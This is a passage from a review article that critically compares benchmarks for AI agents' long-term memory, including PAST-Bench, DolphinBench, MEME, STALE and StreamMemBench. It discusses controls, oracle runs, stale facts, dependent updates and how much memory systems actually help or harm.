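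Here $wp$ measures whether the agent saved what it was supposed to learn, judged by keywords and the number of new entries. Recall accuracy, $ra$, measures how correct the later answers were, with an answer scored as zero if the expected kind of retrieval isn't in the logs. The third part, $uc$, measures whether the agent updated what it had stored and then answered correctly. The fourth, $rh$, compares scores on later episodes far from the original lesson with scores on those close to it. The fifth, $pr$, is the share of saved entries that were irrelevant.

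With MiniMax-M2.7, both Hermes and another agent called nanobot gained 0.13 from retained state, but their evidence scores were 0.64 and 0.57, respectively. Nanobot's gain came mostly from the update scenarios, and its logs showed no consistent pattern of writing and then reading. A third agent, Agent-Zero, scored 0.08 lower with retained state than without it, and its evidence score was 0.39.

The evidence score isn't independent of success, because three of its parts include the agent's performance on the later episodes. It can also penalize an agent that stores a fact in a form the testers didn't expect. When Xue and colleagues stopped giving credit for keywords, the ranking stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

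Xue and colleagues describe the matched runs as "a strong design control rather than a causal proof." This slightly understates the evidence for the overall effect. Turning access to retained state on and off is an intervention, so a consistent gap is good evidence that access changed the scores. Their caution is justified about how it changed them, because the switch removes notes, skills, files and histories together, so we can't tell which one mattered. They suggest deleting, replacing or corrupting individual items in future work, which would measure something close to the effect $D$ of a single memory.

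The results also have limited precision. Over three runs, the gain with MiniMax-M2.7 was 0.13 ± 0.04 for Hermes and 0.15 ± 0.06 for the fully modified version, so these runs don't show which is better. A language model grades the open-ended tasks, and in a check of 48 samples, its score was within 0.25 of the average human score for only 69 percent of them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the scenarios and were also tested on them, although only GPT-5.4 finished near the top.

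Checking what was written to memory is useful outside PAST-Bench too. When Zhan and colleagues first ran Mem0 on MemoryArena's web searches, they did not shorten the session records, and the service rejected those above its size limit. As a result, Mem0 answered only 32 of 142 questions, never reached a final question, and solved none of the 20 searches. Comparing this result with a no-memory run and an oracle run would have put Mem0's share at or below zero, and a reader would have blamed the way it remembers facts.

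### DolphinBench: passing with the history and failing without it

Rathi and colleagues, who work for the memory vendor Mem0, used no-memory and oracle runs to select the tasks in DolphinBench, which they released in September 2026. The benchmark simulates several years of messages that a startup's chief executive, an infrastructure engineer and a product manager send to their agents. Each history contains about 500,000 tokens of user messages and leads to 200 tasks.

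In one task, the chief executive writes, "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." Months earlier, the executive had mentioned in passing that they still go to Blue Bottle when they are out early enough. The new request doesn't name a café or refer to a usual order, and the agent passes only if it orders from Blue Bottle.

Rathi and colleagues ran each task four times with GPT-5.6-Luna before accepting it. The model had to pass both runs in which it received the relevant messages and fail both runs in which it didn't. They also inspected the failures to make sure that missing information was the cause, not a broken tool. This directly tests whether the agent needs the earlier information and can do the task with it. MemoryArena's tasks did not go through such a check.

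The table shows the share of the 600 tasks passed. The name in brackets is the software that runs the agent:

| Memory system | GPT-5.6-Luna (Hermes) | MiniMax M3 (Hermes) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in memory | 65.67% | 26.50% | 26.33% |
| Mem0 | **70.67%** | 47.83% | 32.33% |
| Honcho | 68.50% | 47.33% | 35.83% |
| Hindsight | 69.50% | 41.00% | – |
| Supermemory | 59.17% | 20.00% | – |

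The company's own product scored best, but it beat Hindsight by seven tasks out of 600, which could easily be chance. It beat Hermes's built-in memory by 30 tasks, and the total cost rose from $61 to $96. With Claude Sonnet 5, Honcho did better than Mem0.

For GPT-5.6-Luna, accuracy is close to the share of the available benefit, because the same model failed every task without the history and passed every task with it. The match isn't exact, because two runs can't rule out luck. If the model would guess a task correctly 20 percent of the time, it still has a 64 percent chance of failing that task twice. Running all 600 tasks again without memory would show how many an agent can pass by guessing.

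The certification doesn't apply to other models. MiniMax M3's score rose from 26.5 to 47.8 percent when Mem0 replaced the built-in memory, so the built-in memory was limiting its score. But nobody has published an oracle run for MiniMax M3 or Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's low scores may be due to memory, the software around the model or the tasks. A stronger model might also infer some answers that GPT-5.6-Luna couldn't.

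In DolphinBench, the agent processes the whole history before taking any tests, and each task is independent and requires only one to four graded actions. Every agent therefore starts from the same fixed user messages, and a mistake in one task can't affect the next, so the benchmark doesn't need resets to a correct earlier state. However, this design can't measure whether an agent can build on its own results over several sessions. Rathi and colleagues list both the short tasks and the separate testing phase as limitations.

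### Hidden differences between memory systems

A no-memory run shows whether a memory system helps, but it doesn't show which part of the system deserves the credit. Wang (2026), in *MemDelta*, changed one component at a time on the recall questions of LongMemEval-S. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 2.2% |
| Randomly chosen passages | 3.2% |
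| Notes written by a model (first 100 questions only) | 42.0% |
| Passages found with MiniLM embeddings | 47.2% |
| The full history | 49.8% |
| Passages found with OpenAI embeddings | 53.4% |

The random passages serve as an extra control. They make the prompt longer without adding the needed fact, and the score hardly changed, so the later gains must come from the content of the passages. The table also shows that the full history is a poor oracle, because retrieval with OpenAI embeddings would then capture 108 percent of the available benefit. With the full history, the model still has to find the fact among about 115,000 tokens, while retrieval gives it about 5,000.

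Changing only the embedding model erased Mem0's lead over plain retrieval. On 88 questions that Mem0 processed successfully, it answered 72.7 percent correctly, while plain retrieval answered 61.4 percent correctly with MiniLM embeddings and 73.9 percent with OpenAI embeddings. Wang describes the second result as a loss for Mem0, but the difference is one question, so a tie is a fairer description. Mem0 also needed about two hours and more than 1,000 model calls to process each history, while plain retrieval needed about a minute and no such calls. The 88 questions cover only two of the benchmark's six question types and leave out dates and changed facts, where Mem0's extra processing might help most.

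The choice of answering model can also reverse the ranking of retrieval and full history. GPT-4o-mini did about equally well with MiniLM retrieval and the full history. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56 percent with retrieval and 70 percent with the full history, while Claude Sonnet scored 45 percent with retrieval and 14 percent with the full history. Sonnet refused 63 percent of the questions when it had the full history, usually saying the information wasn't there. These models are now old, and newer ones may handle long histories better, so the individual rankings matter less than how easily they changed.

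Even a controlled study can compare scores from different sets of questions. *MemDelta* reports that the self-written notes scored 5 points lower than retrieval, but it tested the notes on 100 questions and retrieval on all 500. On the 70 questions about facts the user had stated, which were in both runs, the notes scored 58.6 percent and retrieval 75.7 percent, a gap of 17 points.

Wang recommends that testers include plain retrieval with a named embedding model and a run with random passages, use at least two families of models, and report the resources used to write the memories. The same precautions apply to tasks in dependent sessions. For example, if two memory systems in MemoryArena use different embeddings, a difference in their scores may have little to do with how they organize memories.

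### When memory lowers the score

Some tests check whether memory harms performance. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,050 cases in which the earlier conversation can lead the model to a worse answer. In 850 of them, the history is valid in its original setting but misleading for the new question. The other 200 introduce a false or fictional premise about safety, such as a wrong definition of a medical term. In one case, the model has to reach 24 using the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1. Without memory, it finds the answer, 4! × 1 × 1 × 1. With a history of similar puzzles that needed only basic arithmetic, it keeps trying basic arithmetic and fails.

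All five memory methods lowered the average score. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.2 without memory and between 54.7 and 71.2 with it. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, scored 81.8 without memory and between 62.9 and 71.0 with it. The scores cover format, relevance and efficiency as well as correctness.

A longer prompt doesn't explain the fall. On a set of cases where the user moves on to a new task, Gemini scored 92.3 without memory, 94.4 with a harmless version of the history and 31.1 with the trap. In another set, the history includes a warning that the drug epinephrine is dangerous for one child with a rare condition, and the user then asks about a different child who needs it. The average score was 84.3 when the warning was calm and 69.4 when the user also insulted the model for having recommended the drug.

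Wang and colleagues made sure that every final question could be answered without the history, so memory could add almost nothing but had many chances to do harm. These results therefore don't show that memory is harmful in general. The right measure here is the plain difference from the no-memory run, because the share of the available benefit has a denominator close to zero and is meaningless. A written warning about the traps raised scores by 11 to 15 points with Gemini and by 3 to 4 points with Qwen, without lowering scores on LongMemEval.

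Chen and colleagues have a different benchmark, also called MemTrapBench, that measures how memory helps and harms an agent on the same tasks. An agent attempts each of the 231 browser tasks without memory, with a helpful memory, with a plausible but wrong one, and with one from an unrelated task. Qwen3.5-27B completed 22.5 percent of the tasks without memory. The helpful memory raised that score by 30.7 points, the wrong one lowered it by 21.2, and the unrelated one changed it by 1.3.

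On 684 ordinary WebArena tasks, memories generated automatically from earlier attempts raised one model's score and lowered another's, each by less than 2 points. Small average changes like these can occur when gains on some tasks offset losses on others, which testers can check by comparing each task's results with and without the memories.

### Rankings that change as the history grows

The best memory system for a short history may not be the best for a long one. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested this with fictional users. A program first generates a timeline of facts about each user's life, and a language model then writes chats and emails that contain those facts. The answers to the questions come from this timeline rather than from someone's reading of the conversations, which avoids many of the errors found in LoCoMo.

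Six users have histories of nine weeks, with questions after weeks 3, 6 and 9. Spencer compared four memory designs with a no-memory control and with the full history:

| | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Notes with a size limit | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Embedding search | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Graph combined with notes | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
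| Full history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |

The no-memory score is above zero, probably because some questions ask about things that never happened, and an agent that knows nothing rightly says it doesn't know. More importantly, the score hardly changes over time. Later questions did not become easier to answer without memory, so the changes in ranking must have another cause.

Scores with the notes were 5 points higher than with the graph in week 3 and 12 points lower in week 9. Keeping the notes within their size limit meant dropping old material, and recall of facts from the beginning of the history fell from 96 to 72 percent. The graph kept everything, and recall of the same facts rose from 94 to 100 percent. An agent with the full history also recalled nearly all of them, which supports the explanation that they had been dropped from the notes.

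With only six users, the statistical evidence for the reversal is modest. The graph gained on the notes for five of them, and the gap stayed the same for the sixth (p = 0.063). When a second model judged all the answers, the graph gained for all six (p = 0.031). For week 9, the first judge ranked the combined design above the full history, but the second ranked the full history higher. Spencer has released a software library based on the combined design and so has an interest in how it performs.

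The histories were about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, short enough for the model to read in full. The study has no oracle run, in which the model is given only the relevant facts, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors a better memory system would prevent.

Spencer checked the write step directly by comparing the stored memories with the planned facts. The agent missed 1.6 percent of questions about facts that a memory system had stored correctly, and 24.2 percent of questions about facts that were distorted or missing. Difficult facts may be harder to store and also harder to use, so storage errors may not explain the whole difference. The agent still correctly answered about three-quarters of the questions about distorted or missing facts, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the stored memory is accurate.

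## When the remembered fact has changed

In January, a user tells an agent that they work at Alder, that the office is at 12 Mill Street, and that they cycle there. They add that if they ever leave Alder, they will take the train to work. In March they mention, in the middle of another request, that they have started at a company called Birch. In April they make three requests:

| Request in April | What the January notes suggest | Correct action |
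|---|---|---|
| "Fill in my employer on this form." | Alder | Enter Birch |
| "Buy whatever monthly pass I need for work." | None, since the user cycles | Buy a train pass |
| "Send this parcel to my office." | 12 Mill Street | Find out the new address first |

Everything the agent saved in January was accurate at the time, but acting on it in April would be wrong in all three cases. For the form, the agent has to replace the old employer with the new one. For the pass, it has to combine the January rule with the March news to infer that the user now takes the train, because the user never said so in March. For the parcel, it has to recognise that it doesn't know the current address, because the old address was tied to the old job and no session contains the new one.

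The April session depends on both the January and March sessions under the earlier definition of causal dependence. An agent that remembers only the March session can fill in the form but has no reason to buy a train pass. The parcel is harder to use as a test, because an agent that has forgotten everything would also ask for the address.

### Replacing an old value

The notes "I work at Alder" and "I've started at Birch" match the question "Where do I work?" about equally well, so a similarity search can easily return the old one first. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured how often this happens with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. On the 468 facts kept for testing, embedding search ranked an outdated statement first 53 percent of the time, and keyword search 59 percent.

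Sorting the top two results by date put the current statement first in 92.5 percent of cases. But the old statement was still next to it, and one of the two models that read the results answered less accurately than with unsorted results. In another comparison, two methods returned the same first result for every question and differed only in the other results. When the statements had no dates, accuracy with the two methods differed by 30 points for one model and 66 for the other.

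Overwriting the old statement avoids this if the system can detect that two statements describe the same fact. A method that looked for the person's full name ranked the current value first 97 percent of the time, but only 17 percent when later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". With short forms, a method that accepted partial matches ranked the current value first 71 percent of the time.

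These facts are public, so a model might know them from its training. Murshed checked this by asking the two models the questions without the stored statements, and they got 9 and 24 percent right. This is a proper no-memory control, but the benchmark uses a stream of single statements instead of whole sessions and scores only the answers.

### Facts that depend on other facts

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tests propagation and recognised uncertainty directly. It has 100 episodes, half about a person's life and half about a software project. In each, a user and an assistant talk over five relevant sessions mixed with unrelated ones, about 35,000 tokens in all. There are six tasks:

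- **Exact recall:** repeat a stored value word for word.
- **Aggregation:** combine facts from different sessions.
- **Tracking:** list all the values a fact has had, in order.
- **Deletion:** stop reporting a fact that the user asked to remove.
- **Cascade:** give the new value of a fact that depends on something that changed.
- **Absence:** recognise that such a fact is now unknown.

Cascade and absence differ only in whether the user stated a rule. Let $p^*$ be the new value of the fact that changed and $\phi$ the rule, if there is one. The correct answer about the dependent fact is then

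$$v^* = \begin{cases} \phi(p^*) & \text{if the user stated a rule} \\ \bot & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

where $\bot$ means "unknown". For the user who changed jobs, $\phi$ turns "no longer at Alder" into "takes the train", while the office address becomes $\bot$.

Jung and colleagues tested six memory systems, all running on GPT-4.1-mini. Two search the raw conversations, two (Mem0 and Graphiti) extract facts from them, and two keep notes in files. The table shows the share of correct answers, with two runs without a memory system at the bottom:

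| What the model received | Exact recall | Aggregation | Tracking | Deletion | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 5% | 16% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Embedding search | 96% | 33% | 46% | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 67% | 35% | 43% | 21% | 3% | 0% |
| Graphiti | 3% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Single notes file | 94% | 45% | 77% | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| Karpathy Wiki | 11% | 18% | 27% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
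| Full transcript | 100% | 27% | 69% | 45% | 3% | 3% |
| Only the relevant facts | 100% | 47% | 98% | 62% | 74% | 37% |

The six systems average 3 percent on cascade questions and 2 percent on absence questions. The conference abstract by Jung and colleagues gives 2.9 and 1.4 percent, but the current paper leaves out ten absence questions that had the wrong answer key. In one episode, the user cycles to work because of where they live and says they will take the subway if they move. After the move, the system with the notes file answers, "You bike to work."

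Most systems had stored both the rule and the change. In an episode that Jung and colleagues traced through all six systems, four failed to retrieve the change. Embedding search and Mem0 did retrieve it, but the model still gave the old answer.

The later question requires the earlier sessions, since the values have invented names that no model could have seen in training. However, MEME has no run with an empty memory. In the run it labels "no memory", the model could read the full transcript. A filter partly makes up for the missing control by giving credit on deletion, cascade and absence only if the system also answered correctly before the change. PAST-Bench, by contrast, runs its update scenarios both with and without retained state. MEME also scores only answers, so we can't tell whether a system that reports the subway correctly would buy the right ticket.

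### What raised the scores, and at what cost

Better instructions for saving and retrieving, fewer unrelated sessions and a stronger answering model made little or no difference to cascade scores. The largest gain came from having Claude Opus 4.7 maintain the single notes file, which raised scores on 20 episodes from 0 to 32 percent for cascade and from 8 to 60 percent for absence. When the answering model received only the relevant facts, it scored 60 percent on cascade and 80 percent on absence, although that run covered all 100 episodes.

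Opus recorded each rule on a separate line, such as "if health condition changes, exercise routine becomes yoga 2x/week." When a fact changed, Opus looked for the lines that depended on that fact and wrote in the new values. If there was no rule, it removed the old facts and noted that the user had to confirm them again. Answering the later question then required only a lookup.

Using Opus raised the cost per episode from about 6.5 cents to $1.52, or 23 times as much, though the conference abstract put it at about 70 times. Because Opus reworded and reorganised the notes, exact recall fell from 95 to 60 percent and tracking from 70 to 20 percent. Three repeat runs with a different answering model gave 38 percent on cascade and 43 percent on absence, so the gain on cascade held up and the gain on absence was smaller. Opus did not similarly improve Mem0 or Graphiti, which break the conversation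 into small facts and lose the conditions attached to them.

The near-zero scores are also partly due to the benchmark's standard prompt, which tells the model to answer with only the value and not to explain. When Jung and colleagues instead told it to identify the rule, check whether the source had changed and then answer, embedding search's score rose from 3 to 34 percent on cascade and from 0 to 42 percent on absence. This prompt tells the model which method to use, and exact recall fell from 95 to 55 percent, but the systems evidently had more usable information than the main results suggest.

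GPT-5's result shows that forgetting can be scored as recognising uncertainty. With GPT-5 maintaining the notes file, absence rose to 28 percent, but cascade stayed at 0 and exact recall was only 25 percent. In one episode, the model responded to the change by replacing a file of 32 entries with four new ones, which deleted the commute. It then answered that it didn't have the information, and the benchmark counted this as correct. The filter couldn't catch the error because the system had still known the commute before the change. A tester can detect this kind of forgetting by also asking about a fact that should have stayed the same.

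### Changes that nobody announces

Users in MEME state their dependencies, with remarks like "if I move, this would change." When Jung and colleagues removed such remarks from 20 episodes, accuracy on the absence task fell from 37 to 4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 64 to 20 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though both models received only the relevant facts. Real users seldom explain, for example, that their office address depends on their employer.

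Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 cases in which a later remark silently undermines an earlier one. In one, a user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark asks about each case in three ways:

- directly ("does the user still commute by cycling?")
- with a false assumption ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?")
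- through an ordinary request ("Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?")

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models and memory systems, with 55.2 percent overall. When both remarks concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, it got 92 percent of the direct questions right, 71 percent of the ordinary requests and 30 percent of the questions with a false assumption. When the change had to carry over to something else, as with the leg and the bicycle, the figures were 69, 55 and 14 percent. The model had the whole history in its context, so the errors weren't due to missing information. It could often identify a fact as out of date when asked directly, but still answer as if the fact were true when the user's wording assumed it.

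Some cases are open to dispute. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The expected inference is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a careful assistant might ask whether they have moved. There is also no comparison run without memory. A suggestion to take the bus would suit someone with a broken leg even if the agent had forgotten the accident, so the grading model has to check the reply for signs that the agent took the injury into account.

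Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that checks old entries whenever new information arrives and marks them current, outdated or unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. Most of its lead over Gemini came from rejecting false assumptions. But on ordinary requests, which are closest to what an agent does, it scored 32 and 43 percent, below Gemini's 71 and 55.

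*PACMI* (2026) proposes a similar method, which passes each change along recorded links between memories. Its own test of 100 cases supplies those links, so it doesn't test the hard part of the office example, which is realising that the address depends on the employer.

### Checking before acting

An agent with tools could look up Birch's address in a company directory or ask the user, rather than stop at "I don't know." *MOMENTO* tests whether agents make such checks in 161 service tasks involving bookings, orders and searches. People role-played the earlier sessions, and a language model plays the user in the current one. The agent can retrieve past sessions by topic and date to find out what the user preferred, left unfinished or changed their mind about.

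A run succeeds only if the final database is correct, the reply meets the request and the agent called the right tools in the right order. Merin and colleagues ran each task three times:

| Model | Database correct | Right tools called | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 72.9% | 71.5% | 67.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82.4% | 81.5% | 75.2% | 42.2% |
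| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 73.9% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5% | 84.8% | 78.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 85.9% | 75.2% | 44.7% |

Even the best model solved fewer than half of the tasks every time. Most failures involved missing tool calls, mainly the skipped checks mentioned earlier. Merin and colleagues conclude that agents misjudge the user's current state because they treat the record of earlier sessions as up to date.

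That explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the missing calls. An agent might skip the same checks with a customer it had never met. The paper reports no test of this, but a tester could give the agent the same final request without the earlier sessions and count the checks again. If the agent then checked more often, that would show that the history had led it to skip checks.

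The benchmark's tasks are meant to draw on earlier sessions. Annotators verified that the tasks could be completed, but nobody tested whether they could be completed without the history. If Merin and colleagues are right about the cause, these agents relied too much on memory, whereas most memory benchmarks test whether agents remember too little.

### What happens to notes over 50 sessions

In real use, facts change while the memory system is condensing and reorganising what it has stored. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* follows ten memory systems through 50 sessions (about 122,000 tokens) and asks questions at ten points. Some facts never change, while others, such as the user's current coworking space, change as often as 24 times. The table shows two kinds of loss at session 50 for six of the systems. "Lost" is the share of unchanging facts no longer in memory, and "outdated" is the share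 of changing facts for which the agent gave a value other than the current one.

| Memory system | Lost, GPT-6-luna | Outdated, GPT-6-luna | Lost, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Outdated, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0% | 54% | 0% | 56% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 85% | 0% | 81% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Summary, rewritten each session | 56% | 13% | 60% | 35% |
| Latest session plus a summary | 97% | 4% | 88% | 13% |
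| Notebook edited by the model | 9% | 6% | 1% | 4% |

Systems that keep everything tend to return old values, while systems that rewrite their memory keep up with changes better but lose facts that were still true. The paper concludes that no system does best on every kind of loss, which is correct but understates how well the notebook does. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the notebook has the best score, or close to it, on all four kinds the paper measures. This may be partly because the summaries had to fit into about 2 percent of the length of the history and the notebook had no such limit.

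How well the notebook retains facts also depends heavily on the model. With the older GPT-4o-mini, it lost 76 percent of the unchanging facts. In one case, the user had said they were loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence, and the model recorded the brand as a shop. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. From then on, the notebook contained only other people's brands, and by session 50 the agent confidently named the favourite of the user's college roommate instead.

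Replacing the model that maintains the memory can also cause stored facts to be lost. The researchers switched models at session 30 and compared the result with the same run without the switch. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a condensed memory from Haiku 4.5, the share of stored facts that survived to session 50 was 64 percentage points lower. The switch made almost no difference for systems that store raw passages.

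The figures for outdated answers come from a severe test, in which details such as a person's coworking space changed every other session, far more often than they do for most people. In longer runs, embedding search led to the current value 97 percent of the time when each fact had six versions, but only 32 percent of the time when it had 30. Murshed's facts had only about two values each, yet search ranked an old one first more than half the time. The two results are compatible because Murshed counted only the top result, while the agents here saw several dated results, could search up to five times and had instructions to use the most recent information.

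Questions about the changes themselves were harder. With the full history in its context, GPT-6-luna correctly counted a fact's versions 92 percent of the time when there were six, but only 6 percent when there were 30. A system that kept a running count would avoid this problem, but it would have to start the count before it received the question.

The questions can't be answered without the earlier sessions, because the facts are invented and appear nowhere else. The paper includes no run with an empty memory, but in some runs the model receives the relevant evidence directly. In those runs, GPT-6-luna answered nearly every question correctly, so most of its errors came from storing and finding the facts. The main results are for direct questions. When the researchers instead asked for something that depended on the fact, such as an email to the user's current nutritionist, accuracy fell,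 and only a minority of the failed replies asked the user for the missing detail. These replies were drafts, so this still tests text rather than actions.

### Learning from a correction

If the agent does send the parcel to Mill Street, the user will probably correct it. *StreamMemBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether feedback like this improves the next task. It uses written logs of a week in the lives of six people who wore cameras. The agent receives the log in five-minute pieces, then a request that depends on something in it. A simulated user confirms the answer or supplies what was missing. The agent then gets a different request that depends on the same fact.

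With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the eight memory systems did 18.7 points better on average on the follow-up than on the first request. The follow-up might have been easier, so Liu, Ren and colleagues ran 160 cases with and without saving the first exchange. Success was 23.1 percent on the first request, 27.5 percent on the follow-up without the saved exchange and 40.6 percent with it. Saving the exchange therefore accounts for 13.1 points of the 17.5-point improvement from the first request to the follow-up.

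Most of that gain came from cases where the user had corrected the agent. Success on the follow-up rose from 19.5 to 35.0 percent after a correction and from 54.1 to 59.5 percent after a confirmation. Since the user states the missing fact when correcting the agent, the follow-up mainly tests whether the agent kept what it had just been told. The agent still failed the follow-up in 80 of the 123 corrected cases.

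The follow-up requires the fact from the log, but an agent that used the log well could succeed without the first task or its feedback. The comparison tests only the effect of the saved exchange, because the log stayed in memory in both runs and no run had an empty memory. The benchmark also scores written replies, not actions.

The systems differed widely in how they handled corrections. In the main results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MemOS used the correction in its immediate reply 77 percent of the time but passed only 4 percent of the follow-ups. When the researchers inspected some of its failures, they often found the needed fact in the saved memories, but the system hadn't retrieved it for the new request.
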